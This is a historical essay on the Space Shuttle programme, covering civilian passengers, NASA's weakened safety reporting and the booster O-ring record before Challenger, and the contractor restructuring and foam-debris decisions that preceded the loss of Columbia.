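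Whether the managers lied about the risk or made an honest mistake matters a great deal in judging them. It matters less to a passenger, who is as badly informed either way. Consent rules such as the FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants* (2006), which apply to private spaceflight today, are limited too, because a company can tell its passengers only about risks it has recognized.

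Feynman also suggested that McAuliffe understood the true risk better than NASA's managers wanted the public to believe. He meant this as a tribute to her courage and gave no evidence of what she knew. If he was right, she consented with a better understanding of the risk than she could have gained from the agency's official position.

### Late additions to the crew

NASA often chose passengers late. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had added 16 payload specialists to missions 41-G through 61-C, seven of them less than five months before launch. By then, planners had already fixed the crew's timetable.

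NASA's written rule set a later deadline, 11 weeks before launch, and the commission found that NASA did not enforce it. Even if enforced, the rule would have let NASA add a passenger more than two months after the plans were supposed to be final.

Adding a passenger late to one flight could disrupt others. In the autumn of 1985, two months before 61-C was due to launch, NASA added a payload specialist to a crew that already had seven members. The commission does not name him in describing the case, but Nelson appears in its list of late additions to that flight. To make room, NASA moved Gregory Jarvis, an engineer from Hughes Aircraft, to Challenger's next mission, 51-L, which was three months from launch. Jarvis's experiments went with him, so planners removed two other experiments from 51-L and would have had to find room for them on later flights.

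The move put Jarvis on the flight that killed him, though it did not cause the accident. Each late addition did indirect damage by taking up the time of planners who were already overloaded. Leonard Nicholson, who managed mission integration in Houston, told the commission that his staff had complained to headquarters, but that "our concerns do not carry much weight" against the political advantages of a late change.

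### Were the passengers a sign of the false label?

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board treats the passengers as part of the mistake, writing that the loss of Challenger shattered the "illusion" that the Shuttle was operational and safe enough for members of Congress and a teacher to fly on. The order of events gives this some support, because the crew of each test flight was two professional astronauts and no payload specialist flew until after Reagan's declaration. In June 1983, the Christian Science Monitor made the same connection, reporting that the Shuttle was making space flight "so routine" that the task force wanted NASA to plan for reporters and educators.

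But NASA planned to carry passengers before it declared the shuttle operational. It had promised to do so in 1972. In April 1981, days before the first launch, Bilodeau said NASA would be able to take "everybody but the walking wounded", and the task force was working months before the ceremony at Edwards. The plan and the declaration both came from the promise of routine flight, and the declaration made the plan easier to carry out.

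Most of the people in the table also had a reason to fly that did not depend on the Shuttle being safe. NASA wanted specialists aboard Spacelab 3 because its research on liquid drops and on materials needed people with expertise in those fields. Walker ran his company's equipment and helped build improvised tools for a malfunctioning satellite. NASA could have flown such people on a vehicle it openly called experimental, much as engineers fly on test aircraft.

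This defence has a weakness, because the experiments may not have needed specialist passengers. Chris Kraft, who directed the Johnson Space Center, believed that career mission specialists, many of whom had doctorates, could operate all of them. Rick Chappell, the chief scientist at Marshall, accepted that they could operate most, but thought that since the Shuttle could take passengers, it might as well take a few who had spent their careers on the research. That is a sensible reason to fill a spare seat on a safe flight, but a weaker reason to expose one more person to a 1 in 100 chance of death.

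People who join an expedition know that it is one, but NASA was telling the public, and perhaps itself, that this part of the exploring was over. That weakens another defence of flying passengers, that explorers have always taken volunteers. The task force made a similar comparison when it noted that military and scientific expeditions choose people for a purpose.

The seats given to Garn, Nelson and McAuliffe are therefore better evidence for the board's view than the other 21. Legislators who vote on a programme's budget might learn something useful by flying on it, and a journalist could have reported on the shuttle as an experimental vehicle, but McAuliffe was going to teach schoolchildren from orbit. It is hard to believe that NASA would have planned this if its managers had thought she had a 1 in 100 chance of dying.

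### After Challenger

Ladwig was in Washington for a meeting about the journalist flight when Challenger broke up. NASA put that programme on hold and never flew a journalist on the Shuttle. It resumed flying payload specialists in December 1990, most of them scientists or astronauts from other countries. The last was Ilan Ramon of Israel, who died on Columbia in 2003.

Barbara Morgan was still waiting to fly. The National Education Association, once a critic of the teacher programme, now pressed NASA to send her, but one NASA chief after another put off the decision. Truly, who had served on the task force, said on his last day as head of the agency that NASA should probably fly her.

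A request from John Glenn, the first American to orbit the Earth and by then a senator in his seventies, finally moved NASA to act. Ladwig, who was at the meeting about the request, disliked hearing colleagues say that Glenn "deserved" a flight, since other former astronauts could claim the same. He also thought little of the medical experiment that became the official reason. If NASA was going to fly Glenn, he asked, what about Morgan? Fred Gregory, who ran NASA's safety office, suggested making her an astronaut to get around the fear of flying another civilian. Glenn flew in October 1998 as a payload specialist, and Morgan joined that year's astronaut class.

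Educators disagreed about whether flying a teacher was worth the danger. One critic told Education Week (1998) that Morgan's flight was "a stunt" because she would be taking "a small but real risk" for a brief effect on schools. Mary Futrell, who had led the National Education Association at the time of the accident, conceded that the flight was partly window dressing but asked, "why not?" After NASA announced in 2002 that Morgan would fly, the historian Howard McCurdy told Education Week (2002) that changes since 1986 had made the Shuttle "only marginally safer". He compared the risk of dying on a flight to that of major surgery.

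Morgan flew in August 2007, 22 years after NASA chose her as McAuliffe's backup. By then NASA had stopped presenting the teacher as a passenger. Morgan had completed the full astronaut training and flew as a mission specialist, with the same duties as the rest of the crew. According to Education Week (2006), NASA was still trying to correct the popular idea that teachers would go into space mainly to give lessons.

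## What operational status changed in NASA's safety checks before Challenger

The passengers were a public sign that NASA considered the Shuttle's testing finished. Inside the agency, some safety checks were changing too. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident heard many hours of testimony before its members realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the conference call the night before Challenger's launch, and the team that managed the countdown did not include one.

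### The duty to report problems

NASA managed the Shuttle at three levels. Each project office looked after one part of the vehicle, and the office for the solid boosters was at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The project offices answered to a programme office at Johnson Space Center in Houston, which answered to headquarters in Washington. A 1975 rule required project offices to tell the programme office about every problem with flight-critical hardware, any trend they saw, and what they had done to close each problem.

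In March 1983, four months after the first operational flight, NASA narrowed this duty. Project offices now had to report only problems with hardware shared by different parts of the Shuttle, or with the physical connections between parts. They no longer had to report other flight safety problems, or trends. Martin Raines, the director of safety, reliability and quality assurance at Johnson, proposed the change, and an official signed it on behalf of Glynn Lunney, who ran the programme.

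In a memo of 19 May 1986, Raines wrote that he had wanted to streamline the system because the old requirements were not productive for the operational phase of the Shuttle. This is the most direct evidence that operational status changed a safety rule. He was writing after the accident, more than three years after the change, and may have been looking for a respectable reason, but a safety director in his position had little to gain by inventing this one. The commission found it hard to understand why he had proposed the change, and harder to understand why the programme office had approved it.

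His reasoning would make sense for a mature vehicle. If engineers already know how every part behaves, a project office can deal with a worn bearing itself, and managers in Houston lose little by not reading about it. While a vehicle is still being tested, nobody knows which surprises matter, so the people who oversee the whole vehicle need to hear about them.

Marshall kept compiling monthly lists of open problems, but in 1984 and 1985 it sent none of them to the programme office. The long list of recipients included only one person at Johnson, an engineer in the flight control division. A safety contractor at Johnson received statistics about the problems but no descriptions of them.

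A second reporting route still formally existed. In October 1981 Lunney had ordered that, starting with STS-2, every official in-flight anomaly should go before a programme board, with a diagram of the problem and a signed form to close it. He attached sample paperwork from STS-1, which was marked "Flight Test". The commission suggested that people might have thought the 1983 change replaced Lunney's order, especially since the programme had become operational in the meantime. This is speculation, because the commission quotes nobody who read the order that way. The words "Flight Test" were also on the sample, not on the form itself.

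### Fewer people to check

After the test flights, the safety and quality offices at Marshall shrank, and headquarters reorganized its own offices and transferred staff. The commission wrote that the "apparent reason" was a belief that "routine" flights would need less of this work. It does not quote anyone giving that reason for the staffing changes, though Raines gave it for the reporting rule. Retirements, hiring freezes and moves to the space station programme also reduced the number of skilled people preparing Shuttle flights in these years, so operational status may not explain every loss.

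By 1986 the chief engineer at NASA headquarters, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the Shuttle's maintainability, reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Meanwhile, more flights were producing more anomalies for the staff to track.

Other weaknesses had no clear connection with the declaration, since they would be bad for an experimental vehicle too. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality was supposed to check hardware developed by the science and engineering department, but he reported to that department's director. At Kennedy, most safety offices reported to the managers responsible for getting the Shuttle ready to launch.

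NASA set up the Crew Safety Panel in April 1974 to look for hazards to Shuttle crews and advise the programme on dealing with them. It had ten members from Johnson and one each from Marshall, Kennedy, the Dryden flight research centre and the Air Force. Astronauts, engineers and project managers took part, and the panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. NASA expected it to work only "during the design, development and flight test phases", so eight years before Reagan's speech, the agency had already planned to do without the panel once the Shuttle was operational.

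But the panel had effectively stopped work by 1980, before the Shuttle flew. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with another group that took over neither its members nor its job. Its charter called for it to work throughout the four test flights, so the July 1982 declaration can't explain why it stopped. At most, the charter gave NASA no reason to revive the panel after the declaration.

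### The booster joint before the declaration

The commission traced the loss of Challenger to the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster. NASA called this kind of connection a "field joint" because workers assembled it at the launch site instead of in the factory. The rim of one segment fitted into a groove in the rim of the next. Two O-rings ran around the joint, one behind the other, and putty on the inner side shielded them from the burning fuel.

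The seal depended on pressure. When the fuel ignited, hot gas would press on the putty, which would compress the air between it and the first O-ring. The compressed air would force the ring into the narrow gap between the two pieces of metal and close it. If gas got past the first ring, the gas would force the second ring into place the same way.

In 1977 Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, filled a casing with water at about one and a half times the pressure of an ignited motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would close the gap in the joint. Instead the metal bent apart, widening the gap by up to 0.052 inches at the first ring. The gap was opening just when the rings had to fill it, and later tests showed that the second ring could lose contact with the metal.

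Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause serious trouble, but engineers at Marshall did. In October 1977 Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign. He drafted two memos for John Miller, the head of Marshall's solid motor branch. The first, in January 1978, warned of "hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure". The second followed a year later, and the commission found no reply to Miller. In February 1979 Ray visited two O-ring manufacturers, and people at one of them thought NASA was asking the ring to do more than its designers had intended.

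In 1980 a committee checking whether the Shuttle was fit to fly asked for more tests of the joint, including firings with the fuel at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA replied that the tests already done or under way were enough, and that September the committee accepted the motor. In November NASA rated the joint Criticality 1R. The "1" meant that the joint's failure could destroy the Shuttle, and the "R", for "redundant", meant that it had a backup, in this case a second ring. Yet according to the entry recording the rating, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal after the motor had reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure.

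The first damage in flight came on STS-2, in November 1981. Hot gas eroded the first O-ring of a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion inspectors ever found on such a ring in a recovered booster. The Shuttle was still officially in testing, and Lunney's order about anomalies was less than a month old, but Marshall did not enter the damage in its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it at the headquarters readiness review for STS-3. The commission's sources for the damage include a December 1981 memo to James Beggs, the head of NASA, so he may have known. NASA's formal system therefore failed to track the problem even during the test flights.

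### A stricter rating and a waiver

Tests in May 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the second ring. On 17 December, a month after the first operational flight, they changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1, the class for parts with no backup. NASA therefore formally rated the joint as more dangerous after declaring the shuttle operational than it had before.

The programme required systems like this one to survive a single failure, so the new rating meant NASA had to fix the joint or waive the requirement. Michael Weeks, an official at headquarters, signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before STS-6. Two managers told the commission that NASA had approved it so that STS-6 could fly. Weeks denied this. He said people in the programme had thought of the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

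In the same month, NASA agreed to fly a joint without a dependable backup and excused the booster office from reporting most safety problems to the programme. Many people still believed in the backup. Lunney, who was involved in approving the waiver, assumed that the second ring would work unless the parts fitted unusually badly. Staff at Thiokol and Marshall kept rating the joint "1R" on problem reports, and a contractor's tracking system at Marshall still listed that rating more than five weeks after the accident.

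NASA had also underestimated how many other parts belonged in the highest class, Criticality 1. The space historian Logsdon reports in *Return to Flight* that NASA listed 617 Criticality 1 items at the time of the accident and 1,568 after reviewing the whole vehicle, though it may have applied stricter criteria the second time.

### Damage on flight after flight

After assembling a joint, ground crews pumped air between its two O-rings to check for leaks. The putty could hold the pressure and hide a leaking ring, so early in 1984 NASA raised the test pressure for field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, from 50 or 100 on earlier flights. The stronger test blew holes in the putty. When the motor ignited, a hole could direct a jet of hot gas at one spot on an O-ring.

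The commission lists several other changes at Kennedy that may have made the damage more common. Crews stopped inspecting O-rings at the launch site, NASA changed the putty and the pattern in which crews applied it, and a new contractor took over assembly. NASA was also reusing more of the casings. The commission does not say why NASA dropped the inspection or connect that decision with operational status, though an agency that considered its testing finished might well drop an inspection.

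The commission's flight-by-flight record shows how the damage increased. The table also includes the joints between the motors and their nozzles, which had O-rings too:

| | STS-1 to STS-9 | 41-B to 61-C |
|---|---|---|
| Flights whose boosters engineers could inspect | 8 | 15 |
| Flights with damage or heat marks at a field joint | 1 | 6 |
| Flights with damage or heat marks at a field or nozzle joint | 2 | 12 |

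The commission writes that more than half of the later missions had field-joint damage, but its own record lists such damage on 6 of 15, including one with only a heat mark. "More than half" is true only if nozzle joints are also counted. Someone who looked only at the field joints could reasonably have missed the trend. If damage had been equally likely on every flight, an increase at least as large as the one observed would have occurred by chance about 19 per cent of the time for field joints alone, but less than 2 per cent of the time for both kinds together.

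Damage to the nozzle joints also became more common as NASA raised the pressure used to test them, which suggests that the higher pressure was a cause. These joints were damaged on 12 per cent of flights before the increase, 56 per cent at 100 pounds per square inch, and 88 per cent at 200.

NASA's safety staff never did this analysis. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality at Marshall, told the commission that they had the numbers, and that if they had assembled them properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you". Some people working on the joint knew about the cause. Brian Russell of Thiokol and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, testified that they had known the leak test could make holes in the putty. They kept the higher pressure to be sure that the first ring would seal.

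The most alarming case before Challenger was mission 51-B, in April 1985. In one nozzle joint, the first ring never sealed and eroded by 0.171 inches, although analysts had calculated a maximum of 0.070. The second ring had begun to erode too. In July, Marshall told Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, that a higher test pressure would solve the problem. Crews had already used that pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded. The commission found that Moore had been misinformed about the procedure.

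Mulloy also imposed a "launch constraint", which NASA used for safety problems serious enough to stop a launch. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He saw the constraint as a duty to re-examine the problem before each flight and check that the damage was still within what NASA had already seen and tested. NASA's rules required him to report the constraint to the programme office, but he did not.

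In December 1985 Marshall wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Russell asked for the O-ring problem to be closed, although he was on the team still trying to solve it. When the commission's chairman asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed before Challenger flew. Mulloy called this a mistake by the people who ran the system, and said it was why the constraint had not come up at the readiness review.

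Marshall had also not yet entered the O-ring damage from 61-C in the system, and Challenger's crew took off without knowing about that flight's brake damage. The commission concluded that if NASA could not deal with such problems between flights, it was either flying too fast or needed a stronger safety programme.

### Would a different label have saved Challenger?

The 1983 change kept problem reports from the programme office, but headquarters learned about the erosion in other ways. At a readiness review in March 1984, senior managers approved mission 41-C while accepting that some O-rings might erode. Hans Mark, the deputy head of NASA, asked for a formal review of the joints, which Thiokol did not finish until August 1985. On 19 August, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every known case of erosion. They recommended faster work on a solution but said it was safe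 to keep flying. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough that NASA should have corrected the problem before another launch, but NASA flew five more missions before the Challenger accident.

Under the old reporting rule, engineers in Houston would have seen the problem every month. They had not designed or made the joint, so they might have asked harder questions. But headquarters had the same evidence and let the shuttle keep flying, so there is no strong reason to think Houston would have stopped the flights.

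Logsdon quotes Richard Truly, who took charge of the Shuttle programme after the accident, as saying, "I don't think calling it operational fooled anybody within the program." Truly regretted that the label sent the public the wrong signal, and thought NASA would have to treat the Shuttle as a test programme for many years. In a history of its Houston centre, NASA similarly writes that the public saw Shuttle flights as largely routine by 1985, although each orbiter still needed careful inspection and repair after flying.

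Truly knew the programme well, having flown on STS-2 and STS-8, but he left NASA in October 1983 and was away for the two years in which O-ring damage became common. The commission took a different view and suggested that managers "may have forgotten" that the Shuttle was still in research and development.

Raines's memo suggests how operational status could matter even if Truly was right. A manager can drop a rule written for a vehicle's test flights without believing that the vehicle is safe. Raines may have known that the Shuttle was dangerous, but he still treated its reporting rules as belonging to a phase that was over.

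### Pressure, judgement or habit

The commission blamed a safety system too weak to withstand the pressure of a growing flight schedule. Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager in 1986, described five communication or organizational failures that contributed to the decision to launch, and the commission traced four of them to the safety programme. NASA lacked proper reporting requirements, did not analyse trends well enough, misstated how critical the joint was, and left safety staff out of important discussions.

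If this explanation is right, operational status deserves a substantial share of the blame, because it helped justify both the schedule and the cuts to safety work. But only the reporting requirements have a documented link to that status. The wrong criticality rating dates from 1980, and the commission's explanation for the staff cuts is an inference.

The House Committee on Science and Technology published its own report in October 1986. Logsdon describes it as repeating the commission's main criticisms with some differences in emphasis. The committee placed more of the blame on poor technical decisions that senior people at NASA and Thiokol made over several years. They knew hot gas was damaging the seals but did not act decisively. The 1983 waiver and the August 1985 briefing are good evidence for this view.

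On the committee's account, the operational label mattered much less, since better reporting would not have helped people who already had the facts. The label could still have affected their judgement, because stopping to redesign the joint would have delayed the many satellites now waiting for the Shuttle. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote that the accepted position had been "to fly without fear of failure" while engineers looked for a solution. He thought this was mistaken and warned that it could lead to deaths. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When the commission asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

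In her 1996 book on the launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and she rejected the idea that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. When they saw unexpected damage, engineers and managers analysed it, found reasons to think it would stay within limits, and formally recorded the risk as acceptable. Similar damage on the next flight then seemed normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance".

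Much of the record fits her account. After the January 1985 launch, the coldest before Challenger's, Thiokol described the damage as "not desirable but is acceptable". Earlier reviews had approved flights because analysts expected no more than 0.090 of an inch of erosion, and a ring missing 0.095 of an inch had sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of about 5 per cent. But Marshall did not always act "within the rules", since it was required to report its launch constraint to the programme office and did not.

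If Vaughan is right, engineers had begun explaining away the joint's behaviour after the 1977 tests, so the declaration did not start this habit. She also found that people in the programme expected problems because they knew the Shuttle was a new and unusual machine, which supports Truly's view that the label had not fooled them. Her finding also weakens the case that calling the Shuttle experimental would have saved Challenger, because engineers can get used to damage on a test vehicle too. They need to decide beforehand how much damage would make them stop, and keep to that limit. Mulloy agreed with a commissioner that when erosion exceeded the maximum NASA had expected, it decided it could tolerate that as well.

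## The Shuttle as a mature system, and the Columbia board's finding, 1986–2011

NASA did not fly the Shuttle for 32 months after losing Challenger. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, after flights resumed in September 1988, the agency no longer called the Shuttle operational in the sense that an airliner is. But it still planned as though the Shuttle could launch on or near whatever date NASA set.

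In 1990 a White House committee led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine wrote that the Shuttle had "yet to demonstrate an ability to adhere to a fixed schedule". It also expected NASA to lose another orbiter within several years. Technical problems later grounded the whole fleet three times, for a month or more each time. NASA nevertheless assumed that the Shuttle could serve the International Space Station on a regular timetable. From 1998 the station depended on the Shuttle to deliver most of its remaining parts, and later to change its crews, so a late launch delayed the station too.

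### "A mature and reliable system"

The Shuttle's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power in the decade before 2003, while NASA's budget as a whole lost 13 per cent. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any overspending on the space station had to come out of NASA's money for human space flight, where the Shuttle was the only other large programme. Shuttle managers at NASA told GAO they were worried about finding the further savings they needed. Daniel Goldin, who had run the agency since 1992, had said in 1994 that when he asked for cuts, people told him they would affect safety, and that he thought this was "a bunch of crap".

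Goldin asked a team under Christopher Kraft, the former director of the Johnson Space Center, to propose a much cheaper way of managing the Shuttle. In its report for NASA, published in March 1995, the team concluded that the Shuttle had become "a mature and reliable system" that was "about as safe as today's technology will provide". The team reasoned that NASA could therefore supervise the Shuttle much less closely and hand its operation to a single company. It also recommended that NASA reduce its safety and quality offices "without reducing safety".

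In the same report, Kraft's team complained that the programme was still in "a quasi-development mode", which kept costs high. They advised NASA to freeze the design and save any later changes for occasional batches, which should make the vehicle "more re-usable and operational". The team seems to have regarded continued development as an avoidable expense rather than something the vehicle still needed.

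There was a reasonable case for some of this. NASA was running the Shuttle through 86 contracts with 56 firms, and Kraft's team thought this blurred who was responsible for what. Poor communication had contributed to the Challenger accident. Every change to a spacecraft can introduce a new fault, and the Shuttle had by then made 42 safe flights in a row since Challenger.

However, those 42 flights rule out only loss rates above about 7 per cent, or one flight in 15, at 95 per cent confidence. They were too few to show that the Shuttle was reliable enough for NASA to check it less. A vehicle could also be "as safe as today's technology will provide" and still be very dangerous.

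The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel attacked the report that May. Congress had created this group of outside advisers after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The panel wrote that calling the Shuttle's systems mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". It thought the Shuttle might never be mature enough for its design to be frozen completely. It also objected that Kraft's team had dismissed people with honest doubts as partners in an unnecessary "safety shield".

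José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Bill Clinton in August. Two teams of engineers at Kennedy, one from the government and one from the contractor, had always checked each other's work. Garcia thought this expensive arrangement was the main reason for the Shuttle's success, and he believed NASA was about to dismantle it.

### One contractor and fewer inspections

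NASA accepted Kraft's advice. The two largest Shuttle contractors, Lockheed Martin and Rockwell, formed a joint company called United Space Alliance, and NASA gave it a contract without competition, effective 1 October 1996. The company prepared the orbiters, assembled the boosters, trained the crews and carried out many inspections that NASA employees had previously done. NASA still owned the vehicles and decided whether to launch.

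The contract required United Space Alliance to meet a set of safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee, but it also let the company keep 35 per cent of whatever it saved. NASA moved from "oversight", in which its own staff inspected the work, to "insight", in which they followed it through reviews and statistics. It cut the number of mandatory government inspections by more than half.

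The Shuttle's workforce was shrinking at the same time:

| | 1993 | 1995 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 2,959 | 2,195 | 1,718 |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 22,387 | 17,281 | 15,744 |
| Total | 30,091 | 25,346 | 19,476 | 17,462 |

The total workforce fell by 42 per cent in nine years, and the number of NASA employees fell by 55 per cent. More than a third of the reduction had happened by 1995, so Kraft's report can't have caused all of it. The largest drop came in the two years after the report, which had given NASA an argument for further cuts.

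Some officials wanted to privatize the Shuttle completely. In 1998 Congress told NASA to plan for eventual privatization. A NASA paper of August 2001 proposed transferring the orbiters, the launch teams, and the astronauts who flew as pilots and commanders to a private operator. A month later the programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, suggested moving 700 to 900 NASA employees to a private organization. He argued that this would be safer because NASA had split its expertise between itself and the contractor and was unlikely to get it back. The new George W. Bush administration replaced these plans with a broader study of who should run the Shuttle, which was unfinished when Columbia was lost.

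It's hard to say how much the contract itself increased the danger. In 1996 NASA's safety panel, which had been so critical of Kraft, reviewed the restructuring, including the plans for independent safety checks and a smaller workforce, and concluded that the changes had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia board also found no evidence that combining the contracts had by itself made the Shuttle technically riskier. But it did find that NASA had lost experienced engineers, come to rely on the contractor to spot problems, and made an already weak safety system more complicated.

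After two close calls on one flight in July 1999, NASA asked a team under Harry McDonald, the director of its Ames Research Center, to examine how it maintained the Shuttle. NASA's *Shuttle Independent Assessment Team Report*, published in March 2000, rejected the idea that the vehicle was "operational" in the usual sense, because it would always need extensive maintenance by highly skilled people. The team also worried about "success-engendered safety optimism", by which it meant accepting a risk only because nothing had gone wrong so far.

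NASA's head of space flight pointed out in a letter that the report had fully endorsed further flights, once NASA had dealt with the team's most urgent points. NASA stopped cutting staff and began hiring. It also planned to spend $1.836 billion over five years on Shuttle improvements, but reduced that by a third the following year because flying had become more expensive.

### How falling foam became a maintenance problem

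Foam insulation covered the external tank to keep the liquid fuel cold and stop ice from forming on its surface. NASA's original requirements allowed no debris to fall from the parts of the tank where it might hit the orbiter, except material that normally wore away in the heat of the climb. The orbiter's heat shield only had to withstand impacts of up to 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny dropped from one foot.

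The Shuttle broke this rule on every flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board calculated that orbiters came back with an average of 143 marks in their tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across, and thought that foam had caused most of them. Engineers said they would have struggled to approve the first launch if they had known how much debris would fall. But the orbiters kept landing safely, and technicians kept repairing the tiles. By 1990 NASA was describing foam as a "turnaround" issue, meaning that it affected how long it took to prepare an orbiter for its next flight.

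Some of the largest pieces came from the "bipod ramps", two wedges of foam that workers shaped by hand around the struts joining the tank to the orbiter's nose. Before Columbia's last flight, the left ramp had lost foam at least six times:

| Flight | Foam lost | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Recorded an anomaly and closed it after repairing the orbiter |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | part of a patch 28 inches across | Recorded an anomaly and made vent holes in nearby foam |
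| STS-50, June 1992 | 26 by 10 inches | Recorded two anomalies; one office called the damage an accepted risk, another said it was no safety issue |
| STS-52, October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Recorded no anomaly and asked for a study |

On STS-112 the foam hit one of the boosters and left a dent three inches deep in its insulation. NASA's photographic experts recommended recording this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required engineers to fix the problem, or show that it was not dangerous, before the next launch. The programme's control board, which Dittemore chaired, decided against this and asked the tank's managers to find the cause and report by 5 December, although the next mission, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline was later moved to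 after Columbia's flight too.

At the readiness review for STS-113 on 31 October, the manager of the tank project argued that it was safe to fly. He said, incorrectly, that nobody had changed the design of the ramp. He also said that the people who applied the foam had long experience, that lost foam had never endangered a flight, and that the chance of losing more was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The board later pointed out that this meant the chance was just as high as before.

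NASA's safety office used 61 flights to estimate a 99 per cent chance that the foam would stay on. It probably counted one loss among 122 ramps, two per flight. The office left out three earlier losses that NASA knew about, ignored the flights without usable pictures, and treated the right ramp as equally likely to shed foam as the left, though the right had never been seen to do so. When the board looked only at flights with good pictures of the left ramp, and included Columbia's last flight, it found seven losses in 72 flights, or about one in ten.

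The argument from past success was even weaker. NASA knew of four flights on which the left ramp had lost foam, and all four had ended safely. Like the four test flights, these were too few to rule out that losing foam there would destroy an orbiter about half the time.

The people at the review eventually agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" rather than not a safety issue. This was more candid, but it didn't fit NASA's own definition, which required that engineers understand the risk and think it unlikely to happen again. The foam came off about once in ten flights, and nobody knew why.

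### The date of 19 February 2004

NASA also had a strong reason not to wait. The space station was $4 billion over budget, and the White House had told NASA to prove it could keep to a plan before asking for a larger station. The test was the launch of Node 2, a connecting module, planned for 19 February 2004. Each month the Shuttle and station managers told the head of NASA how many spare days remained before that date. Managers in the human space flight programme received a screen saver that counted down to it.

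The date had been realistic when NASA chose it in 2001. By late summer 2002, after several delays, NASA needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months. Managers added work over the winter holidays and considered a third shift. If STS-113 had slipped past early December, the crew on the station would have exceeded their 180-day limit in space.

Senior managers told investigators they had felt no undue pressure, but many of their subordinates disagreed. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board believed the subordinates. It thought the schedule had influenced the decision to keep flying after STS-112, but it could not show that anyone had knowingly put the schedule ahead of safety.

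Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 on a research mission unrelated to the station. Foam from the left ramp hit its wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage from orbit, but managers refused. The chair of the mission's management team looked up the reasoning behind the October decision and called it "lousy" in an e-mail, but the team kept treating the strike as a maintenance problem. According to the board, engineers had to prove that the orbiter was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it.

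NASA had acted differently in December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger. Debris from a booster hit Atlantis, and the next day Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the orbiter with a camera on the robot arm. Atlantis landed with 707 marks and a missing tile. A thick aluminium plate happened to lie under the missing tile and may have kept the heat from burning through. Columbia had no robot arm on its 2003 flight, but managers could have asked for images from other sources.

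### What the board found

In its formal statement of organizational causes, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced the accident to the Shuttle programme's "history and culture", including the compromises NASA made to get the Shuttle approved, years of tight resources, changing priorities, schedule pressure, "mischaracterizations of the Shuttle as operational rather than developmental", and the lack of an agreed national vision for space.

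The statement also lists practices that had developed at NASA. People relied on past success instead of testing why something had failed to meet its requirements. Barriers within the organization kept safety information from people who needed it and discouraged disagreement. Nobody managed the parts of the programme as a whole, and an informal chain of command made decisions outside the rules.

The board did not rank these causes, but it said Kraft's report had led NASA to believe that it could step back and let a contractor take more responsibility for safety, and that it could fly useful missions without continually studying the anomalies that a developmental vehicle produces on each flight.

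The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded from this that NASA should treat the Shuttle, and all human spaceflight, as a "developmental activity". It wanted managers to worry less about the schedule, search "relentlessly for the next eroding O-ring, the next falling foam", correct such faults at the source, and make the vehicle better able to survive them.

The Columbia board proposed, as its main organizational remedy, a technical authority independent of the Shuttle programme. Programme managers, who have to care about cost and dates, would no longer decide when the vehicle could depart from its technical requirements. A separate group of engineers, with its own money and no launch date to meet, would set the requirements and approve any exceptions.

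The board took this idea partly from the US Navy, which had separated the two roles in its submarine and nuclear reactor programmes. NASA had granted exceptions, called waivers, for 3,233 of the 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the orbiter, including items with a backup. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

The board also recommended that NASA recertify the Shuttle before flying it beyond 2010. Engineers would have to re-examine the aging vehicle, from its materials to the way its systems worked together, to find out whether it was still fit to fly.

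### Was the Shuttle still developmental after 112 flights?

The answer depends on what "developmental" means, and the board used the word in more than one way.

"Developmental" can mean that nobody has demonstrated the vehicle's reliability. Before Columbia's last mission the Shuttle had flown 112 times with one loss. That record shows, with 95 per cent confidence, a reliability of at least 96 per cent. This was good for a rocket, since the board reported failure rates of 2.9 per cent for the Air Force's expendable rockets and 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. It was nowhere near good enough to show that the Shuttle was comparable to an airliner, as NASA had promised in 1972 that it would be. Whether the Shuttle was developmental in this sense therefore depends on whether NASA was comparing it with rockets or with airliners.

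A vehicle may also be developmental because its design is still changing, as the Shuttle's was. In 1993 NASA committed to lifting at least 13,000 pounds more on each flight to the station, which took about 30 measures, including redesigned hardware. In the same month as Kraft's report, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report* (1995) welcomed progress on a new version of the main engines. The tank's foam also changed in 1997, when NASA gave up Freon, although workers still used it on the ramps they sprayed by hand.

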